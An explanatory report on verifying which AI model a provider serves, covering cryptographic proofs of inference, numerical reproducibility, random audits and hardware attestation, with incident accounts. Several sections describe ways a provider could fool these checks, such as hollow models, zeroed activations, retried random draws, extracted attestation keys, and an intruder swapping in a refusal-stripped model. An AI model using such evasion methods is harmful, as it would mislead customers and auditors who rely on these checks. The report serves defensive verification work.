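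The prover has no formal guarantee either. This matters little to a customer, because a sound verifier rejects a false statement however the prover made the proof. It matters more to the provider, because a mistake in the code that masks the secret values could expose the model's weights.

### How do the systems compare?

The speeds below are for different models, machines and kinds of statement, so they can't be used to rank the systems. The zkLLM and FlashProve speeds come from *Sable*'s comparison, and the Attestable figures are the company's claims.

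| System | Model | Hardware | Tokens per second | What the proof covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | Llama 2, 13 billion parameters | One A100 | 2.6 | A 2,048-token sequence, with approximate non-linear steps; hides the weights |
| DeepProve (2026) | GPT-2 and Gemma 3 | Not named in the abstract | 2.9 and 1.4 | Every generated token |
| Sable (2026) | Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters | One RTX PRO 6000 | 41 to 65 | Every generated token, the sampling and the stopping point; does not hide the weights |
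| FlashProve (2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, about 16 billion of 400 billion parameters per token | One H100 | 110 | By default one token after a window of up to 1,024; hides the weights |
| Attestable (2026) | Gemma 4, 31 billion parameters | One H100 | 53 to 77 | Sequences of up to 16,000 tokens; no public code |

Researchers disagree about what zkLLM proved. *Sable* treats it as a proof of inference for a 13-billion-parameter model. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) says zkLLM covers only specific components, such as softmax, the step that turns scores into probabilities. *DeepProve* presents its own system as the first to prove every token in a reply efficiently. It reports that checking a proof takes 1 to 3.7 seconds, and that the system proves 1,855 tokens a minute when many machines share the work.

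To allow for model size, *Sable* divides proving time by the number of tokens and the number of parameters each token uses. By this measure, zkLLM takes 30 trillionths of a second, FlashProve 0.56, and Sable 0.48 to 0.75 on Qwen2.5-32B. Newer chips account for part of the gain since 2024. The result also depends on the kind of model. On a mixture of experts, Sable takes 3.4 to 6.3 trillionths, 6 to 11 times as much as FlashProve. But Sable proves sequences of up to 16,384 tokens. Attention, the step that relates each token to all the earlier ones, makes up about half the work at that length, compared with a small part at FlashProve's 1,024 tokens.

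Both systems are slower than ordinary serving by a similar factor. Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as its own serving program, and about 90 times as long as SGLang, a faster public one. At a rental price of $2.50 an hour for the chip, proving a 4,096-token request costs 6.4 cents. Sable's proof is 135 MiB, much larger than FlashProve's, and takes 19 seconds to check on one processor core.

An earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens for Llama 4 Maverick. FlashProve proves the same number in about nine seconds when it works on a full batch, which is over 5,000 times faster. Infobae took the VerInf figure from a report by Anthropic, which developed FlashProve.

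Attestable, a start-up that announced $20 million in funding in August 2026, claims that its proofs are only 4 to 8 MiB and take less than a second to check. If those figures hold up, such proofs would remove much of the burden on customers. noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference*, an analysis of the launch, notes that the company labelled the figures alpha results and published neither the name of its proof system nor a soundness analysis. Anyone can run FlashProve or Sable to check the claims made for them, but nobody outside Attestable can repeat its measurements because its code is not public.

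Song's FlashProve-Next aims to prove answers from unmodified serving software, which neither of those systems does. So far its proofs have mostly covered small models. A proof for a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds on a graphics chip. The argument that the proof hides the weights is still incomplete.

### What the provider must supply

1. A commitment for each model version. Further training or a different quantization changes the weights, so each needs a commitment of its own. UA.News' *Anthropic develops FlashProve to verify AI responses* reports that laboratories would have to publish one for every model they release. The provider must also fix the lookup tables and scales, because changing them changes the model as surely as changing the weights does. *Sable* uses a second hash for these. Customers need to get both values from a source they trust, and not from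 the server they are checking. The provider of a closed model should publish them before it serves the model, in a place where customers and evaluators can all see the same values. When FlashProve's commitment runs out after 16.5 million requests, the provider must also give customers some reason to believe that the next one contains the same weights.

2. Proving capacity. At FlashProve's speed, a service that handles a billion tokens a day would need about 105 H100s running without pause to prove everything. It could instead prove a random sample, provided that it has to answer before it learns which requests the customer will pick. If it sends one request in ten to a cheaper model, 50 randomly chosen proofs would expose it with a probability of 99.5%. A researcher who needs evidence for one result would still have to be able to ask for that proof.

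3. An exact encoding of requests. The customer has to rebuild the token sequence that the model processed, down to the last space. The provider must therefore publish the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, and the template that it wraps around messages. It also has to disclose any system prompt or commit to it. The settings belong in the encoding too. *Sable* includes the temperature, the maximum length and the tokens that end an answer, because without a stopping rule a server could cut an answer short and still prove it. Random sampling also needs a rule for the seed. Even when the customer supplies a random number for it, as in Sable, a server could refuse requests until one of the customer's numbers gave an answer it liked. Customers can guard against this by counting refusals, or by revealing the number only after the server has committed itself to answering.

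4. A way to deliver proofs through the interface. A FlashProve proof is thousands of times larger than the text it covers and may be ready only minutes after the answer. The response would need an identifier with which the customer can fetch the proof later, and resellers would have to pass that identifier on. For a billion tokens a day in full windows, the proofs would come to about 18 TB a day. The provider could avoid storing them by keeping the token sequences and settings and making proofs on demand, for as long as it also keeps the old weights. Smaller proofs would help as well. Wang shrinks them by proving that a verifier would accept the longer proofs, and *Sable* plans the same but has built only parts of it. The provider must also keep a verifier available for each version of the proof format, or customers will be left with old proofs that they can't check.

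## Does the proof cover the model that is actually served?

For most commercial services today, the proof would not cover the model that is served. FlashProve and Sable prove what an integer version of a model computes, whereas providers normally serve models in floating-point arithmetic and sample tokens at random. The two versions usually produce the same next token, but they differ often enough that few long replies are identical.

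### Why identical weights can give different answers

Floating-point results depend on the order of the calculation as well as on the machine. Many models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit format in which the only whole numbers available between 256 and 512 are the even ones. The total of 256, 1 and 1 then depends on which addition comes first:

$$(256+1)+1 \;\to\; 256+1 \;\to\; 256, \qquad 256+(1+1) \;\to\; 256+2 \;\to\; 258$$

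On the left, the computer rounds 257 down to 256 twice, so neither 1 is counted in the total. Chips usually keep running totals at higher precision, which makes such differences smaller but doesn't remove them.

The sums inside a language model have thousands of terms. A graphics chip splits each sum into parts, adds the parts in parallel and combines the partial totals. Cankaya (2026) explains in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* that the serving software chooses the split according to the shape of the tables it multiplies. That shape depends on the batch, the group of requests that the chip processes together. A customer's scores can therefore change because other people's requests arrived at the same moment. In Cankaya's tests, the scores changed with the number of neighbouring requests but never with their content. The effect disappeared when the model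 was reading prompts longer than about 4,000 tokens, because the software then used the same split for every batch size.

The changes are usually tiny, and they alter the answer only when two candidate tokens have nearly equal scores. But one different token can change the rest of the reply, because the model computes every later token from the text so far.

A proof that a token had the highest score doesn't cover random sampling, where the provider draws the token from several candidates. Sable also proves the draw, but FlashProve doesn't.

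### How large is the gap?

The FlashProve team compared 192 stored replies from ordinary floating-point inference with the integer model's choices, without running the full cryptographic check. Ticong reports that every reply differed from the integer model's top token in at least one position.

*Sable* gives FlashProve's mismatch rate per position. On two sets of text from WikiText-2, a standard collection of Wikipedia articles, the integer model's top token differed from the 16-bit model's at 6.8% and 9.4% of positions. If mismatches were independent, the chance that a 100-token reply matched throughout at the lower rate would be

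$$(1-0.068)^{100} \approx 0.0009$$

or just under 0.1%. At the higher rate it would be about 0.005%. Mismatches probably cluster where the model is torn between several words, so a formulaic reply could still match from start to finish.

Conventional compression also changes a model's choices. *Sable* compares four versions of Qwen3-32B on perplexity (how badly a model predicts a text), MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems).

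| Version of Qwen3-32B | Top token differs from 16-bit | Perplexity above 16-bit | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit floating point | – | – | 81.8% | 93.9% |
| 8-bit floating point (FP8) | 5.2% | 0.5% | 81.9% | 94.3% |
| 8-bit integer (SmoothQuant) | 7.6% | 1.7% | 81.8% | 94.2% |
| Sable's provable version | 17.6% | 6.6% | 80.4% | 92.2% |

The two conventional 8-bit versions disagree with the original at 5.2% and 7.6% of positions, close to FlashProve's 6.8% on a different model. A customer who excuses mismatches as rounding might therefore also excuse an undisclosed 8-bit copy. FlashProve's looser setting, which accepts some tokens below the top rank, has this weakness. Ticong notes that passing it doesn't establish how the provider generated the text.

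An honest provider would have another problem if it served floating-point replies and could prove only those that happened to match, because whether each proof succeeded would depend on the model's hidden values. Song shows that any such failure rate above zero leaks information, which someone could accumulate by sending enough requests.

### Long conversations, hidden text and hollow models

FlashProve handles at most 1,024 tokens at a time and works only on mixture-of-experts models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). Many conversations are much longer. A reasoning model that produces ten hidden tokens for each visible one would reach that limit after about 93 visible tokens, even with an empty prompt.

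A customer can't rebuild a token sequence that includes hidden text of any length. Song observes that FlashProve and its predecessors don't model hidden prompts or hidden reasoning. FlashProve-Next includes the hidden prompt in the same commitment as the weights. Each proof then shows, without revealing the prompt, that the model received the committed one, and it also covers the hidden reasoning tokens. The customer doesn't learn whether the prompt is a good one.

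FlashProve leaves the model's architecture, meaning the number and size of its layers, public. This gives competitors some information, and it can also mislead customers into thinking that a large architecture guarantees a large amount of computation. Song cites an attack called Hollow-LLM, in which a provider fills much of a nominally large model with zeros or other trivial weights. The proof is still valid because the outputs come from the committed weights, but running the model takes far less computation than its size suggests. Customers are better protected if they rely on a commitment to a model that someone has tested than if they rely on a parameter count.

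Anthropic's warning that proving times might leak information about the weights also matters more in a live service, where customers can see when each proof arrives. Song requires that a proof's size, its arrival time and whether it fails never depend on secrets, which rules out such leaks.

### Serving the provable version

A provider could make the proof cover the served model by serving the integer model itself. The *Sable* team wrote a serving program that computes the integer version of Qwen2.5-32B exactly, and compared it with SGLang running the FP8 version on the same chip. With one request at a time, the integer version generated 27.5 tokens a second, against 25.3 for FP8. With 32 requests, each with a 4,096-token prompt and a 512-token reply, it generated 213 tokens a second overall, against 366 for FP8. A provider with that workload would need about 1.7 times as many chips, not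 counting any needed for proving. Much of the slowdown comes from reading prompts, which took 2.7 times as long. Better software could recover some of the lost speed, since the team's program is new and FP8 serving has had years of tuning.

The integer version of Qwen3-32B was slightly less accurate, losing 1.4 points on MMLU and 1.7 on GSM8K. But it began 527 of its 1,319 GSM8K answers in a conversational, step-by-step style, compared with 92 for the 16-bit version. A provider that switched to the integer version would have to repeat its evaluations, because results for the 16-bit model might not apply to it.

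More precise arithmetic would help some models more than others. Attention compares sets of numbers called queries and keys, which Sable stores in 8 bits. Storing them in 12 bits would remove about a fifth of the excess perplexity on Qwen3-32B. The team estimates that proving would then take 1.39 times as long for 4,096 tokens and 1.78 times as long for 16,384. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, the same change removed all of the excess perplexity.

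The integer calculation must also stay within its permitted ranges, or the provider can't make a proof. The team found no violation in 3.45 million tokens of ordinary text or in 160 deliberately awkward sequences of 4,096 tokens. Someone who knew the weights could still search for an input that caused a violation.

### Making floating-point serving repeatable

Another approach keeps floating-point arithmetic but always adds numbers in the same order, whatever the batch size. Cankaya cites a throughput loss of about 20% for the version that Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, published in 2025. DeepSeek claims minimal overhead for the software behind its V4 models, and a negligible amount for generating tokens. Both estimates come from the developers and may not hold for a provider with different chips and software.

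Cankaya, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that providers can avoid this overhead. In his tests, unmodified serving software gave bit-for-bit identical results when he fixed the type of chip, the software versions, the number format, the way the model was divided among chips and the batch size. Of these, only the batch size changes from moment to moment, so a provider would have to record one extra integer for each pass through the model. The exceptions were certain programs for integer-quantized weights, in which parallel threads add to the same total in whatever order they finish.

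He also wrote an emulator that runs on an ordinary processor and predicts the exact results of four types of Nvidia chip. He tested it mostly on separate blocks of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, and on one full pass through the model.

Repeatability lets someone who has the weights, the full input and the recorded settings rerun an answer and check for an exact match. Customers of a closed model don't have the weights, so repeatability doesn't give them a proof. A mathematical proof of the same computation would have to reproduce the chip's rounding in detail. Nvidia's chips compute exponentials with a shortcut that departs slightly from the standard result, and Cankaya's emulator needed a 4 GB table to copy that one instruction. It also needed a separate profile for each generation of chip.

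### Checking a random part of the computation

A provider could instead leave its serving arithmetic alone and prove only randomly chosen parts of it. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, propose a cheap way to do this. The provider records every activation, meaning every intermediate number the model computes for a request. It commits to the record with a Merkle tree, the kind of tree of hashes that Sable uses for weights. The check then works backwards:

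1. The verifier picks a random activation in the output layer.
2. The provider reveals that activation, the activations that feed into it, and the verifier gets the committed weights that connect them.
3. The verifier recomputes the chosen activation from these numbers.
4. The verifier picks one of the feeding activations at random and repeats the check on it, layer by layer, until it reaches the customer's input.

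Checking isolated activations would work less well than checking a path. The team found that differences between two models showed up mainly in the late layers, so a random check in an early layer would often pass even if the provider ran a different model. A path always goes through the late layers and ends at an input that the provider can't alter.

The provider's work takes milliseconds, compared with minutes for a full proof. In tests on the image classifier ResNet-18 and the language model Llama-2-7B, the check always distinguished two models that behaved very differently. The team also tried to forge records, for example by using gradient descent to find activations that would pass, but failed.

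Those failed attacks are encouraging, but a cleverer one might still succeed. The formal argument covers only a provider that runs a substantially different model, so it may not cover one that runs a lightly quantized copy. The protocol also reveals weights and activations, so a closed provider couldn't use it as it stands, though Anchuri and colleagues discuss ways to hide this data.

Song's FlashProve-Next is meant for closed models. It is a single-author preprint without peer review, so its claims need caution despite the amount of published code and measurements. The serving software runs as usual while a recorder saves the inputs and outputs of each block of computation. After the reply, the provider commits to the record, and a random draw selects which blocks to prove. The proof recomputes each selected block from its recorded inputs and accepts the recorded output if it lies within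 a rounding margin for that operation. Because every check starts from recorded inputs, rounding errors don't build up from layer to layer and the margin can stay narrow.

In Song's calibration on five models, none of the 1.85 million honest blocks failed. Recording reduced throughput on a 4-billion-parameter model by about 1% for a single short request and by 13% for eight long ones.

The number of blocks to check depends on how small a fault the proof must rule out. If a share $\sigma$ of the work is wrong, $k$ random checks all miss it with probability

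$$(1-\sigma)^k$$

Song's target is a success probability of at most $2^{-40}$ after $2^{64}$ private attempts, so each attempt can succeed with a probability of at most about $2^{-104}$. With a threshold of $\sigma = 0.5$, this requires 105 checks in each of three pools, or 315 in all. Lowering the threshold to 0.1 raises the total to 2,073 checks and takes about 6.6 times the proving work.

FlashProve-Next uses 0.5 by default. Song acknowledges that a provider can therefore skip just under half of the committed computation, or replace just under half of the tokens, in every reply and stay within what the proof allows. The formula suggests that 105 checks would usually catch a fault that large on the first attempt, but the security claim doesn't cover such a fault. Smaller faults are easier to hide. If a tenth of the work in one pool is wrong, about one attempt in 64,000 gets past 105 checks,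 and a provider that derives the random choices from a hash can keep trying in private.

Retrying is an even greater danger for schemes with fewer checks. *Seal, Then Sample* checks only three randomly chosen internal blocks, and Song reports that a provider could search for a favourable draw in 12.5 milliseconds. The scheme therefore needs random numbers from an outside source that are revealed only after the provider has committed to its record.

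Song defends the loose default by arguing that the usual ways of saving money make most blocks wrong. Sending a request to a cheaper model makes nearly every block wrong. Quantizing all the matrix multiplications made 68% of the blocks wrong in one measurement, and 100% under the stricter accounting the design uses.

This is a reasonable defense against ordinary substitution, but it doesn't cover a provider that designs its shortcut around the checks. Such a provider could set the intermediate values for most of the prompt to zero partway through the model. The later layers would compute correctly with zeros, so their blocks would pass. Song estimates that this could save about 70% of the work of processing a prompt, while the checks would count only about 4% of the computation as wrong. Nobody has measured how much this would damage the answers, and Song excludes the attack as too exotic.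 The first version also excludes sampling settings that the customer chooses, such as temperature.

### Auditing a random sample of answers

A provider can further reduce the computation needed for proofs by proving only a random sample of its answers. It first commits to every request and answer from, say, one day by publishing a single hash. A random draw that it can't predict or influence then selects the answers it must prove. Customers must be able to check that their own answers are in the committed set, since the provider could otherwise leave out answers from a substituted model. A selected answer without a valid proof has to count as a failure.

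If the provider substituted a share $q$ of the answers, $n$ audits catch at least one with probability $1-(1-q)^n$. For 5% substitution and 60 audits, this is

$$1-0.95^{60} \approx 0.95$$

The number of audits needed hardly depends on how many answers the service gives, so 60 are enough for ten thousand answers or ten million. Catching substitution in 1% of answers with the same probability takes 299 audits. However, a provider that cheats only one customer could easily go undetected if the audits are randomly sampled from all its traffic.

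If proving takes about 72 times as much GPU time as prompt processing, as Help Net Security reported for FlashProve, then proving 1% of requests would add

$$0.01 \times 72 = 0.72$$

of the GPU time that the service spends on prompts, or 0.94 at the heaviest load. The share of the total bill would be smaller, because generating replies also takes GPU time. A service with a million requests a day could make just 60 proofs for about 0.4% of its prompt-processing time. Song relies on the same saving. FlashProve-Next took about 103 times as long to prove a reply from a 0.6-billion-parameter model as the model took to generate it, so proving 1% of replies would roughly double the computing cost.

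Audits of this kind work only if honest answers almost never fail. If rounding alone made 2% of honest proofs fail, 60 audits would produce at least one false alarm about 70% of the time, and a provider could blame rounding for every real substitution. Song's target is at most one honest failure in about a million replies. FlashProve's strict check falls far short of that target on floating-point replies, since none of the 192 stored ones matched throughout. A provider that wanted to use the strict check for audits would have to serve the integer model.

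## What can attested hardware show, and what must the provider supply for it?

A chip can certify which program it is running without checking the program's arithmetic. A provider that uses such chips can keep its floating-point model, random sampling and hidden reasoning tokens, all of which make mathematical proofs difficult. But the customer has to trust the chip's manufacturer and assume that nobody has extracted the chip's secret signing key. Cai and colleagues suggest this method for detecting model substitution because it adds less overhead than a mathematical proof, although it depends on the provider's infrastructure.

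The certificate comes from a trusted execution environment (TEE), the hardware-isolated area of a machine. Not even the operating system can read a TEE's memory, according to the design guide *Confidential Inference Systems* (Pattern Labs and Anthropic, 2025). Debugging tools don't work inside it either, so nobody can watch or alter the program as it runs.

### From boot to prompt

Software on a server loads in stages, for example the firmware, then an operating system, then the program that serves the model. In a common scheme, the hardware hashes each stage before it starts and folds the hash into a running value:

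$$m_i = H(m_{i-1} \,\|\, H(c_i))$$

Here $c_i$ is the $i$-th piece of software, $H$ is a hash function, and $\|$ means writing one value after the other. The final value is the measurement. If someone changes the operating system, the measurement changes, and software that loads later cannot restore the original value, because that would require finding an input that hashes to a chosen value.

The customer can then check the machine before sending it anything:

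1. The machine boots, and the chip measures the software.
2. The program in the TEE generates a pair of keys and never lets the private key leave.
3. The customer sends a fresh random number.
4. The chip signs the measurement, the random number and the program's public key together, using a signing key that the manufacturer vouches for.
5. The customer checks the signature, the manufacturer's certificates and the random number, and compares the measurement with the published value for the approved software.
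6. If everything matches, the customer encrypts the prompt with the program's public key. Only the program that the chip measured can decrypt it.

The answer comes back through the same encrypted channel, which convinces the customer of where it came from. If the customer quotes the answer in a paper, though, readers can't tell whether the customer made it up. The program in the TEE can solve this by signing its answers. OpenGradient's *Private inference*, the documentation of one such service, describes signing the hash of the request, the hash of the output and the time with a key that the certificate covers.

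A chip certifies a program without checking what it does, and the certificate identifies the program only by its hash. Someone has to read the source code to learn whether the program runs the model on the customer's prompt and returns the result unaltered.

### What breaks when a link is missing

Meta built a system of this kind for WhatsApp that summarises users' messages without letting Meta read them, and the security firm Trail of Bits audited it. The firm's *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports 28 issues, eight of them high-severity. Meta fixed 16 completely and four partially before launch, and gave reasons for leaving the other eight, which were minor. Several of the issues were missing links in the chain above.

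Meta's system loaded some settings after the chip had measured the software, so an insider could have added a setting that made the machine load malicious code at start-up without changing the certificate. A provider could use a gap like this to load a different model. The measurement also left out the tables an operating system uses to identify its hardware, so an attacker could have supplied false tables listing fake devices with access to protected memory. Meta now restricts the settings and verifies the tables during boot.

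The certificates also contained no fresh random number from the customer. An attacker who broke into one TEE could have saved its certificate and keys, then presented them indefinitely from a fake server anywhere. Each certificate now includes a random number from the connection it protects.

WhatsApp's check of the chip was also weak. Researchers have extracted keys from older versions of AMD's firmware, so a customer needs to know that a machine has the security updates. WhatsApp's software accepted whatever firmware version the machine reported, so a compromised machine could report a false one. The software now takes the version from a certificate signed by AMD.

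If the signed statement didn't include the program's public key, a provider could keep one machine running the attested program to produce signed statements and answer customers from another. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes a related flaw in how answers are returned at Venice, a service that resells access to models in TEEs. The customer's key for encrypting the answer is sent outside the encrypted part of the request, and Venice's server rewrites it every time. An insider could insert a different key, read the answer and, unless the program also signed its answers, pass on a different one.

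Finally, the provider must publish the expected measurement. Without that value for comparison, a customer learns only that a genuine chip is running some unknown program.

### A loader that accepts any model

Much of the software that serves a model is generic and can run any model of the same kind from a file of weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend making the program in the TEE a loader that doesn't depend on the model's weights or architecture. The same program can then serve many models and rarely needs to change, which makes it easier to review. But if the measurement covers only the loader, it is the same whichever model the provider loads.

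Suppose that providers A and B from the earlier toy example both use a loader $L$. A loads the advertised weights, (3, 1), and B loads (2, 0). If the chip measures only the program, both certificates contain $H(L)$ and the customer can't tell them apart. If the measurement also covers the weights, the certificates contain

$$m_A = H(H(L)\,\|\,H(3,1)), \qquad m_B = H(H(L)\,\|\,H(2,0))$$

A customer who knows the published value for the advertised model will accept A and reject B.

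A measurement of the software alone could miss a substituted model. According to *Notice regarding deepseek/deepseek-v4.1-flash, 8 to 10 November 2026* (2026), published by Prime Intellect, a company that hosts open models, an intruder replaced the weights behind one deployment of a DeepSeek model with a public copy that someone had modified to remove refusals. The replacement stayed in place for about 53 hours. The intruder did not change the tokenizer, the message template or the serving configuration, so a certificate covering only the software and its configuration would have been identical before and during the swap. Scores on two capability benchmarks stayed the same, but refusals on JailbreakBench, a set of 100 harmful requests, fell from 98 to 1.

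A provider can avoid this gap by putting the hash of the approved weights in the measured settings. The loader then hashes the weight file as it reads the file and stops if the hashes differ. An ordinary hash is enough here because the customer relies on the chip and the loader to check it. The check also detects an undisclosed quantized copy.

The same applies to everything else that shapes an answer: the system prompt, sampling settings, add-on weights and steering vectors. The certificate doesn't cover any of these that the provider supplies as ordinary data once the machine is running.

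Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) outlines a design that illustrates the difference between protecting data and identifying a model. Most of the serving software runs outside the trusted part, where engineers can change it often. This software sends work to a small trusted loader, which accepts only programs signed by Anthropic's build server. The signature ensures that several engineers have reviewed the code. A customer who checked the loader's measurement would therefore learn that Anthropic had approved the program that ran the model, but not which program it was.

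The customer's text first passes through Anthropic's API server, which decrypts the request, turns it into tokens and encrypts it again for the loader. The server could add text or choose a different model, so a customer who wanted to verify the answer would also need a certificate for the server. Anthropic calls the security of this server equally important but describes only the other half of the system.

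### What the provider must supply for hardware attestation

1. Processors and accelerators that support it. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine on the processor, but most of a model's arithmetic takes place on accelerators such as graphics chips. A certificate for the processor alone says little about that arithmetic. Nvidia's H100 can form its own TEE and exchange encrypted data with the processor. A provider can also attach an ordinary accelerator to the processor's TEE, but data then crosses between them unencrypted, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that this is not airtight. Their guide leaves out the links between accelerators, which matter for models too large for one chip. A company that serves a model on several kinds of chip, as Anthropic does, needs support on each kind or has to keep attested requests on the ones that have it.

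2. Builds that outsiders can check. Even if auditors have read the source code, the provider might have built the running program from something else. With a reproducible build, anyone can compile the published source and get exactly the same file, and so the same measurement. This has to work at every stage, from the compiler to the final packaged image. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* gives an example from the security company OPAQUE, which reports that two independent builds of its development kit matched across 5,948 files. Large systems are harder, and Trail of Bits found that Meta had made progress but still struggled to make WhatsApp's images fully reproducible. If a build isn't reproducible, auditors can compare the program with its source using analysis tools. A provider that won't publish its source can show it to auditors, and customers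 then have to trust them.

3. A public log of releases. The provider records the measurement of each approved version in a log that it can add to but not rewrite. Otherwise it could run a special version for one customer, publish that version's measurement only to that customer, and leave no trace. Miller notes that logs also let an auditor work out later what ran on a given day. A log doesn't show that a version is harmless, but it gives reviewers a complete list of what to review.

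4. Weight hashes inside the measurement. Each release needs an entry that ties a model's name to the hash of its weights, and further hashes for the system prompt and settings. A provider that edits its prompt often would have to log every edit or let customers see the prompt. It must also prevent anyone from replacing the weights after the loader has checked them.

5. An interface that returns the certificate. It has to accept a random number from the customer and return the signed statement along with the chip manufacturer's certificates. Phala's *Private Inference*, a vendor's product page, describes responses that come with an attestation report for the gateway, a signed receipt and a reference to the attested session with the machine that served the model. Customers also need software that checks the certificate before it sends a prompt and refuses to continue if the check fails. Few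 people will compare hashes by hand.

### What companies have built

Most deployments exist to keep prompts private. Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for requests too demanding for a phone. It publishes the software images for its servers and records their measurements in a public log, and a device sends data only to a server that can show it runs logged software. Google announced Private AI Compute in November 2025 to give similar protection to requests that phones send to its Gemini models. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, a post about Apple's, Google's and Meta's systems, points out that users must still trust the hardware manufacturer, outside network operators and the systems that monitor abuse.

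Users of these systems mainly want to know that the program won't keep or leak their text. A certificate for the loader can show this whichever weights the loader runs, and an Apple user doesn't buy a particular model by name. Model verification needs the same logs and certificates, though, so a company that runs them for privacy has already built much of the system for verifying models.

Cohere, a Canadian AI company, added confidential computing to its Model Vault service on 16 September 2026. Each customer gets a separate deployment on Intel or AMD processors with Nvidia accelerators in confidential mode. Kerner (2026), in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*, quotes a Cohere director as saying that every inference returns a report customers can use to verify the hardware, software and security policies. The director does not mention the model's weights. Intel's Trust Authority,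 an attestation service, holds the approved measurements and checks each machine's measurements against them when the machine boots. Kerner could not establish whether verification also happens on every request. Cohere plans to open the source code of its serving software so that auditors can confirm it doesn't log or export data. Until then, customers can check that a machine runs the approved program, but outsiders can't inspect what the program does.

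OpenAI began testing a similar service, Private Inference, with a small group of business customers in November 2026. *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) reports that prompts and answers stay encrypted inside what the company calls "attested confidential environments". According to IT之家's *迈出“全民隐私智能”第一步*, OpenAI has not disclosed how the system works, who is testing it or when it will launch. It is still acquiring the confidential computing capacity to expand. OpenAI presents the service as protection for customers' data and has not said whether the certificates will identify a model. *Google opens its cloud to rival OpenAI* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Google plans to add confidential computing to the OpenAI models it sells through its cloud, so OpenAI's models may also become available in TEEs there.

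Other designs protect the weights by keeping them encrypted until the machine has proved what software it is running. A key server then releases the decryption key. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* (2025) describes this exchange for a company that runs a closed model on someone else's machines. OPAQUE's standard, the Weight Custody Manifest, lets the model's owner set the conditions for decryption and withdraw access later. These systems come close to identifying the model, because each key release links specific weights to a measured program. But the evidence of that link goes to the model's owner. For it to help the customer, the owner would have to include the hash of the unlocked weights in the certificate.

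Companies that host open models in TEEs can more easily let customers verify the model. NEAR AI, for example, publishes the code and deployment configurations of its confidential service. Anyone can hash the public weights, so a measured configuration that contains this hash would identify the model without the developer having to reveal anything secret. Customers still need to check that the configuration contains the hash, because if it gives only the model's name, the loader could accept other files under that name.

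OpenGradient's TEE passes requests to closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, and signs the answers. The signature can show what OpenGradient's program sent and received, which protects the customer against tampering by the intermediary. It can't show which weights produced the answer, because the models run on their own companies' machines, outside the TEE.

### What does it cost?

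Hardware attestation takes far less computation than a mathematical proof. In 2024, engineers at Phala, which sells such services, and their collaborators tested language models on an Nvidia H100 in confidential mode. Most typical requests slowed by less than 7%, and large models with long inputs hardly slowed. Nearly all the delay came from moving encrypted data between the processor and the accelerator. Models that span many accelerators may lose more speed, because the data moving between the chips needs protection too.

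Cohere charges no more for confidential computing than for the standard Model Vault. For a provider, the larger expense is probably the engineering work of making builds reproducible, keeping the log, and reviewing every change.

### Extracted keys

In 2025, researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server could extract attestation keys by tapping the connection between the processor and its memory. Anyone with an extracted key can sign any measurement, so an unprotected machine can present a certificate for the approved software and the advertised weights. Help Net Security notes in its report on OPAQUE that no one can tell from a valid signature whether the key has been taken out of the hardware.

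Another physical attack followed in September 2026. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) describes how an attacker who controls the server and inserts a device between the processor and memory can feed old encrypted data back to a running TEE. Encryption hides the memory's contents, but in this attack it doesn't stop the processor from accepting an outdated copy.

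Defenders reply that such attacks require special equipment and control of the machine, and that data centres restrict physical access to the servers. That is a reasonable answer when a customer fears hackers or a curious employee, but a weaker one when the concern is that the provider itself is swapping models, because the provider may own the data centre. A provider that runs its own machines could extract a key once and then use it to certify any model it liked. That would be deliberate fraud, with staff who knew about it, and the provider could hardly explain it as a load-balancing error. This should deter an established company more than an anonymous reseller.

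Some precautions make an extracted key less useful. Trail of Bits reports that AMD's technology doesn't fully protect against advanced physical attacks, so Meta had to add controls over which processors WhatsApp trusts. Meta also publishes the identities of its authorised machines in outside logs. A key from a second-hand server should therefore no longer be enough to pass as one of them. It also helps if a cloud company owns the machines and the provider controls only the software, because the provider then can't reach the keys without the cloud company's help. Anthropic's design relies on this separation, since it leaves physical security to the companies that supply its computing power.

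### Two breaches in November 2026

A test of whether AI hosts leak prompts revealed the first breach. Between July and November, the security company Dragos sent about two million prompts through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many hosts. According to Network Security Magazine's *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft*, each prompt contained a unique link or fake credential, so any use of it proved that someone had read the prompt. OpenRouter removed three hosts. Accounts differ on which three, but Miller and ENTER.CO's *OpenRouter expulsa a tres proveedores de IA por filtrar prompts* both include Phala.

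Phala, which runs only TEE-based services, disclosed that an attacker had compromised a server handling requests for a DeepSeek model on 21 and 22 October, and possibly until 8 November. Miller explains that the server was running in a developer bypass mode, which switched off the protection. The attacker also needed access to systems outside the TEE, and got it through Phala's monitoring dashboard. Miller thinks the TEE would have stopped the attack if Phala had used it properly.

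The breach shows that a provider's claim to use TEEs gives little assurance unless each customer's software requires a certificate and rejects machines in bypass mode. It doesn't show that anyone can forge a certificate. These checks matter especially for people who reach the provider through an intermediary, because the intermediary may be the only party able to run them. Steve Phillips, an open-source developer, had already reported production traffic passing through Phala software in bypass mode.

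Phala had also had a breach in June. A flaw in the interface for managing its confidential machines let an attacker add a script that ran before the customer's own program and may have read the program's decrypted settings, according to Phala's *Security incident notice* (2026). Phala patched the flaw and told affected customers to replace their machines and change their secrets.

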